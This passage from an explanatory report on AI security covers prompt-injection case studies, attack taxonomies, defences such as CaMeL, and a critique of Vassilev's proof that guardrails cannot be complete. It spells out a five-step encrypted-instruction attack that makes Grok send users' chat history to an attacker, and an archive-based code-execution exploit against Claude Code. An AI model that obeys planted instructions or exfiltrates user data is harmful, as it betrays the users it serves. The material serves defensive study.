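Willison describes a 2026 public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and failed to extract its secrets. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs the same year, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier decides which of the agent's actions to allow. Those attempts covered 72 scenarios, so the test was less varied than the total suggests. Willison sees real progress in such results but notes that 6,000 failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail too.

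### The Grok case

In August 2026, the security company Adversa published an attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), Rony Utevsky, a researcher at Adversa, developed the method, known as "cryptographic context injection". It has five steps:

1. The attacker publishes a web page containing encrypted instructions and the key to decrypt them.
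2. A user asks Grok to summarise the page.
3. Grok decrypts the instructions and follows them.
4. The instructions make Grok assemble a fake decryption key, which actually consists of the user's data.
5. Grok sends the fake key to an address that the attacker controls.

Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack in which the model decrypts text from a page in its own sandbox, the isolated space where it runs code. Filters that scan the page as ordinary text detect only scrambled characters. The leaked data included the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and current chat history, according to The AI Downside's *Grok Can Be Tricked Into Handing Your Chat History* (2026). Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. The attack worked in about 40% of roughly 20 attempts, too few for a precise rate, but an attacker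 can expose any number of users to the page.

The attack is mostly straightforward to classify under the NIST taxonomy. It is an indirect prompt injection (.015) against a deployed generative system. The attacker is a third party with resource control, the victim is the user, and the main goal is privacy compromise. It is also partly an integrity violation, because Grok does something other than summarise the page.

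The more specific number is less clear. Vassilev and colleagues use .036, "leaking information from user interactions", for attacks in which the model persuades the user to reveal something. Its title seems to fit a stolen chat history, but Grok already had the data. Their description of .039 includes sending a user's uploaded data to an attacker's address, which is closer to what happened, though a chat history is not really a "connected resource".

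The encryption is a form of what Vassilev and colleagues call injection hiding, which they list as a technique for integrity attacks. Here the attacker used it for a privacy attack. Their example is Base64, which any filter can decode without a key. The attacker also gave Grok the key, so a filter could in principle have decrypted the text, but only by doing the same work as the model. SC Media reports that the method has also bypassed safety rules in Google's Gemini, so it can be used for misuse as well as theft.

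### An exploit without a malicious instruction

Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 5 in auto mode. Willison reports Rehberger's claim that it works 80% of the time. The attacker gets the agent to download and unpack an archive, then run a program that uses Python's standard base64 module, which loads another module called struct. The archive contains a file with that name, and Python runs it instead of its own. In a few runs, Claude detected the malware and issued a command to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

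Willison first discussed this as prompt injection, but changed his mind on 30 August after a commenter pointed out that the model never follows a malicious instruction from the website. He now describes it as "more of a confused environment attack".

The case partly matches the NIST scheme. A third party controls the archive, the user is the victim, and the result is arbitrary code execution, which Vassilev and colleagues specifically mention for agents. But the harmful text runs as Python code, not as a prompt, so the attack could succeed even if the model never read the file. Planting a file with a trusted name is an old trick against ordinary software, and the taxonomy leaves such attacks to other security frameworks. The AI's role is to decide to unpack the archive and run the program without a person checking.

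The boundary between this and prompt injection may not be sharp. Willison had earlier imagined a software package whose instructions tell developers to fetch model files with a second package before running the tests. The second package steals their data. An agent that follows these instructions has obeyed text from an attacker, but the text looks like any other setup guide. Rehberger's exploit doesn't contradict the result of zero in 720, because that test measured prompt injection. A company that relied on the result as a measure of its agents' overall security would have overlooked this risk.

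### What newer taxonomies classify

Chang and colleagues argue that nobody can classify an injection from its text alone. Suppose a document says to send the completed report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary, an agent that sends the report has fallen for an injection. If the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, it has done its job. They therefore classify the injected instruction together with the user's task and the system, using nine dimensions with two options each:

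| Dimension | Options | Closest match in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted source | None |
| Fragmentation | One payload or several | Multi-stage injection |
| Visibility | Visible to the user or hidden | Injection hiding |
| Interpretability | Readable directly or only after decoding or translation | Injection hiding |
| Conditionality | Unconditional or conditional | Triggers, but only in poisoned models |
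| Agent state | No lasting change or a change to memory or settings | None |
| Topic | Unrelated or related to the user's task | None |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes, or only their content | Partly, in examples of hijacking and false summaries |
| Original task | Disrupted or preserved | A passing mention under agent hijacking |

The dimensions separate attacks that share a NIST number. The Einstein document and the GitHub bug report are both numbered .015, but only the document changes the agent's memory. Chang and colleagues chose dimensions that affect which defences can work, whereas the NIST categories mainly describe what the attacker wants and can control. They also checked nine benchmarks for 144 possible pairs of properties, such as a hidden injection that is also conditional, and found that 19 pairs did not appear in any benchmark.

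PIAtlas, the taxonomy by Damianakis and Psounis, covers only how the attacker builds the text. It sets aside the goal and the route by which the text reaches the model, which are central to the NIST scheme. It has six classes:

- Instruction manipulation: commands, including orders to ignore earlier ones.
- Structural spoofing: text formatted to look as if it came from a trusted source, such as a fake system message or tool result.
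- Obfuscation: encoded, reworded or translated text.
- Social engineering: reasons to comply, such as a claim of authority or urgency.
- Scenario framing: a fictional situation or role.
- Output coercion: demands about the form of the reply, such as a ban on refusing.

Damianakis and Psounis compared PIAtlas with 44 earlier schemes and found that NIST doesn't name structural spoofing. This gap is significant because spoofing appeared in 76% of a sample of 4,000 attack templates from a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant, compared with 35% of templates from standard benchmarks. Obfuscation appeared in 69% of the competition templates and 5% of the benchmark templates. These categories can overlap because an attack can belong to several classes. The competition figures show what attackers tried, which may differ from what worked, since only about 2% of entries succeeded.

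PIAtlas also separates two techniques that NIST groups together as injection hiding. It classifies encoding an instruction as obfuscation, because that changes the text the model reads, and putting the instruction in an invisible part of a web page as delivery, because that changes only what people see. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that delivery was decisive in many of the 13 real incidents they examined, and that their six classes can't capture it. Rehberger's exploit falls outside both newer taxonomies because each starts with an injected instruction.

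## Defences and Vassilev's argument that guardrails cannot be complete

### Defences by stage

Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no such proofs exist for the algorithms widely used in modern AI. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them. The table lists the main defences in the 2025 report and their stated limits.

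| Stage | Defence | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Check downloaded data against the publisher's cryptographic hashes, and filter out poisoned examples | Poison is very hard to find in a large body of text |
| Training | Safety training, including practice on known attacks | Models remain highly vulnerable to direct attacks |
| Training | Teach the model which sources of instructions to trust most | No full protection |
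| Training | Remove harmful material from the training data | The model may generalise less well and get worse at recognising harmful content |
| Training | "Unlearning", which tries to remove harmful knowledge after training | Attackers can extract knowledge that the model had supposedly lost |
| Evaluation | Automated tests, expert red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and bug bounties | Testers may miss what attackers with more time, money or luck would find, and results go out of date |
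| Deployment | Mark off untrusted text, for example with XML tags | No full protection |
| Deployment | Use another model to classify inputs or outputs | Attackers can fool the classifier too, and it may fail on the same cases as the main model |
| Deployment | Paraphrase the input, or split it into different tokens | Expense, and sometimes worse answers |
| Deployment | Combine the answers to several randomly altered copies of a prompt | Several queries per prompt, and sometimes worse answers |
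| Deployment | Compare outputs with the system prompt to catch leaks | No rigorous proof that it works |
| Deployment | Limit the number of queries and the detail of the outputs | Legitimate users lose out as well |

Several of these defences work much better against one kind of attack than another. Random alterations tend to break an optimised string, which depends on its exact characters, but a false claim to own a server keeps its meaning after a few typos. A hash shows that a file is the one its publisher released, so it can detect a file swapped through a hijacked domain but not one that was already poisoned when the publisher released it.

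Operators can also log activity and ban abusive users. Vassilev and colleagues include watermarking as a defence, which helps people recognise AI-generated text or images after release, though no known watermark withstands every attack.

### Testing against adaptive attackers

A defence needs to work against attacks that its inventors did not foresee. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that researchers try to break their own defences, but this takes time and many do it badly. Defences that look strong when published often fail soon afterwards.

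In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adaptively attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, designing each attack for the defence it targeted and repeatedly revising it. Their methods included gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, random search and human attackers. Attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

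The original tests mainly used fixed sets of attacks, which aren't adapted to the defence being tested. A low attack success rate in such a test is weak evidence that the defence would stop a determined attacker. The newest models resist many more attacks than the 2025 models did, but anyone comparing results still needs to know how hard the testers tried.

### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

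Web developers solved a similar problem, SQL injection, years ago. The standard fix is a parameterised query. The developer writes the command with a gap for the user's input and sends the input separately, so the database never interprets it as part of the command, even if a user types SQL into a surname field.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (8 December 2025) that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, the fix for SQL injection. A database handles commands and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces the difference. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Suppose a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The developer can label the CV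 as data, but the label is more text for the model to take into account.

David C calls the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection dangerous because it encourages security staff to expect a complete fix. Vassilev and colleagues use the same comparison to explain what causes prompt injection, and it works well for that purpose.

David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In ordinary software, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually repair such a program, but he argues that nobody can fully repair a language model, so an organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to do without the model. He also warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and against any product whose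 seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

### Designing for a model that will fail

Vassilev and colleagues' fallback is to design the system on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if an attacker can reach it. The designer then asks what that output could do. If a model can read a customer database and send emails, the designer should assume it may email the database to a stranger.

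David C gives a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger can't send emails from a user's account, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. Ordinary code has to enforce the rule, because an attacker may get the model to ignore it. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts before an injection works.

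Vassilev and colleagues suggest dividing the work among several models with different permissions, or letting a model reach untrusted data only through a well-defined interface. In the financial assistant, one model could read ACME's filing without access to any tools and return only a number for the operating cash flow. Ordinary code would check that the answer was a number before passing it on. An instruction hidden in the filing could make the number wrong, but it could not reach the other models.

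Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), at Google and ETH Zurich, developed this idea into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks an agent to email ACME's cash flow to her manager. CaMeL handles the request in stages:

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find the filing, extract the cash flow, email it to the manager.
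2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the filing and extracts the figure.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against security policies. It might refuse to send an email if the recipient's address came from the filing.

The privileged model never reads the filing, so the filing can't add a step to the program. On AgentDojo, the agent-hijacking test, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. Within the limits of the policies, the protection comes from the design, so it doesn't depend on how many attacks the testers tried.

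CaMeL doesn't protect the content of the answer. A forged filing could still make the agent email an incorrect cash flow figure to the intended manager. Someone also has to write the policies, and users who must approve too many exceptions may stop reading the requests. The design also does little against misuse, where the user is the attacker and the harmful output is the text itself.

### Vassilev's proof

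Apostol Vassilev has tried to show that the weakness of guardrails is a matter of mathematics. Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, published his argument in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* on 14 May 2026. It extends a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931: no finite set of mathematical rules is enough to prove every mathematical truth. The proofs are also in the preprint, Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. The argument runs as follows:

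1. An organisation adopts a policy, Π, that makes some prompts unacceptable. Vassilev calls these "out-of-policy speech", which avoids the need for a universal definition of harm.
2. A system is aligned if it processes acceptable prompts and blocks unacceptable ones. It is secure if it withstands attacks meant to force it out of alignment.
3. Guardrails are the policies, technical controls and monitoring that enforce Π. They may act on the training data, the model, the application or the underlying infrastructure, and they may examine outputs as well as inputs.
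4. Vassilev represents guardrails as a checker, *C*(*T*, *p*). It returns 1 only if the statement *T* is true and *p* is a proof of *T* that the checker can verify.
5. The set of unacceptable prompts, Γ, is infinite if prompts can be of any length. Given the longest one, an attacker could always add a harmless sentence to make a longer one.
6. For any checker, there is a true statement about Γ that it can't verify, whatever proof it receives. Vassilev takes this step from Gödel, using a version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin.
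7. Vassilev concludes that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy".

Step 6 depends on the length of computer programs. For a given number *n*, *T* is the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, *T* is true for infinitely many unacceptable prompts.

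A program could go through every prompt in Γ and every possible proof until the checker accepts a proof of *T* for some prompt, then output that prompt and stop. The program has to contain the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, plus a fixed amount of other code. If the other code takes 1,000 bits and *n* is a million, the whole program takes about 1,020 bits. If it stopped, it would output a prompt that, according to *T*, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. The checker accepts only true statements, so the program must run for ever, and the checker can never verify *T* for any prompt.

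NIST presented the result in an article of 9 June 2026, in which Vassilev said that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. This wording is more careful than that of step 7, which could be read to mean that a single prompt defeats every policy. Even if the proof works, each policy may have a different weak point, and defenders can update a policy to remove the weak points they find.

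### Does the conclusion follow?

The mathematics in step 6 is standard, but there is a gap between steps 6 and 7. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, while a guardrail only has to determine whether the prompt is unacceptable. When Vassilev introduces *T*, his example is the statement that *x* is unacceptable under the policy, which is relevant to a guardrail, but his proof then uses the statement about length.

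Every prompt in the proof comes from Γ, which Vassilev defines as the set of prompts that the policy deems unacceptable "and blocks". The proof therefore shows that some fact about a blocked prompt can't be verified, but it doesn't produce a prompt that gets through.

Chaitin's theorem applies even to a system that refuses everything, since there are facts about its blocked prompts that no checker can verify. Yet no prompt gets past that system. Vassilev could answer that it isn't aligned because it doesn't process acceptable prompts. A system that accepts exactly 100 approved questions and blocks everything else avoids this objection. It uses a finite list to process every acceptable prompt and block infinitely many unacceptable ones. It meets his definitions of alignment and security, so step 7 can't be true of every policy.

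Such a system would be a poor chatbot because people want to write freely, and the policies they care about depend on meaning. Vassilev's informal argument about language is more persuasive than his proof. A question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and the wording may not show which. A finite set of rules is unlikely to settle every such case correctly.

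Another problem for the proof is that real models accept prompts only up to a certain length, the context window. This makes the set of possible prompts finite, so a guardrail could in principle be a complete list of the forbidden ones. Vassilev replies that the list would be far too long for anyone to check. That is true, but it is a practical limit, and we don't need Gödel's theorem to establish it.

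Vassilev gives a separate proof for finite windows, with two cases. In one, short programs can output every unacceptable prompt, so *T* is false for every such prompt. He counts this as satisfying the theorem because the checker doesn't accept *T*. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify, and a checker should reject false ones.

In the other case, *T* is true for some prompt, and the proof again needs a search program shorter than *n*. With a finite window, *n* can't grow without limit, because a program can output any prompt by containing it. If the window is a million tokens, the longest prompt takes about 32 million bits, at Vassilev's average of four characters per token and eight bits per character, so *T* is false for any *n* much above that. But the search program has to contain the checker, and a classifier with a billion parameters, stored at 16 bits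 each, takes 16 billion bits. This makes the search program about 500 times too long to produce a contradiction. The proof may still work for a short list of rules, but not for the large neural classifiers that many companies use.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Vassilev. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) makes a related argument about finite systems of rules. If a system is given new rules so that it can derive a statement it previously couldn't, the larger system has a new statement that it can't derive, and so on without end. Vassilev told NIST much the same about adding guardrails. Both arguments need a further step to get from an underivable statement to a prompt that works as an attack.

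### Two earlier limits

Vassilev and colleagues cite two earlier theoretical results in the 2025 report, and both have a closer connection to harmful outputs.

Glukhov and colleagues (2023) showed in *LLM Censorship* that no model-based detector can block all impermissible outputs. One reason is that a user can instruct a capable model to transform its answer, for example by encrypting it with a key that the detector doesn't have, so that the detector receives only scrambled text. Another reason is that a user can ask for a forbidden answer in pieces, each acceptable by itself, and put them together afterwards. A detector could block all text that it can't interpret, but it would still have to judge what someone might do with a combination of harmless answers, some of which may have come from another model.

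Wolf and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied the model instead of the detector. They showed that if a model has any probability at all of behaving in a certain way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour. The argument treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved writer and a badly behaved one. Let α be the initial weight of the badly behaved writer. After a prompt *s*, the odds that the text comes from this writer are:

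α / (1 − α) × *P*(*s* | bad) / *P*(*s* | good)

Each sentence that the badly behaved writer is more likely to produce raises the odds in that writer's favour. If each one multiplies the odds by ten, six sentences raise them a millionfold. So if safety training reduces α from one in a thousand to one in a million, the attacker needs only about three more sentences. Only an α of zero rules the attack out, so Vassilev and colleagues conclude that training which weakens an unwanted behaviour without removing it leaves the model vulnerable.

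This result depends on how well the mixture describes a real model, whether the attacker can find sentences that distinguish the two writers, and whether the prompt fits in the context window. But unlike Vassilev's proof, the result is about the behaviour the developer wants to prevent, and it relates the strength of the safety training to the length of the attack.

### What it costs to find an attack

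None of these results shows how long an attacker would have to search. Any password can be guessed eventually, but passwords are still useful because guessing a good one takes too long. Vassilev accepts this point. His proof gives no method for finding adversarial prompts, and he sees this as an opportunity for defenders.

At present the search often takes little effort. Vassilev refers to a "near perfect rate of success" against agents, citing a competition that Zou and colleagues (2025) describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Only about 3% of individual attacks succeeded, just over 60,000 of the 1.8 million that entrants submitted. But when the organisers turned the results into a benchmark, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 queries. A low success rate per attempt is therefore little obstacle to an attacker who can automate the queries.

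The effort needed to find a successful prompt also matters less if that prompt can't do much. Vassilev counts approval workflows and safety interlocks as guardrails, and presents his result as covering AI agents. But a mail-reading agent with no way to send anything can't forward a user's messages, whatever instructions an attacker plants, and this protection doesn't require the designer to recognise the malicious prompt. Such limits can fail through ordinary software bugs or badly chosen permissions, but security engineers know how to work on those problems.

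### Vassilev's recommendations

In the NIST article, Vassilev recommends a change from securing a system once to monitoring and updating it continuously. His approach has three parts:

- Constant red-teaming, to find new adversarial prompts before attackers do.
- Continuous updates, to harden the guardrails against each prompt that the red team discovers.
- Operational resilience, to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

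Defenders aim to make new exploits cost more to find than attackers can afford. Most criminals need an attack to earn more than it costs. Red-teaming and updates raise the cost, because easy prompts stop working and new ones work for less time. Limiting the damage an attack can do reduces what it earns. Vassilev warns that a weakness found in one company's system is soon used against others that share it, so an expensive search can still be profitable if the attacker has enough targets. A government may also be willing to spend more on an attack than it could earn from it.

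These recommendations would hold without the proof. The tests by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues are reason enough not to trust a fixed set of guardrails, and even if a perfect set were possible, a company would need to keep searching for weaknesses as long as nobody knew how to build it. Vassilev and colleagues gave similar advice in the 2025 report, before the proof appeared. They wrote that testing before release is still worthwhile because it can make attacks difficult enough to deter many attackers, but that organisations may need other measures where a model has dangerous capabilities or makes high-stakes decisions.

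A rule added to block one prompt may miss a paraphrase, as David C warns about filters for known phrases, and a broader rule will turn away more legitimate users. But red teams can automate their search for attacks with the same combination of attacker model and judge model that attackers use. They can also test a new guardrail before release, which outside attackers cannot do.
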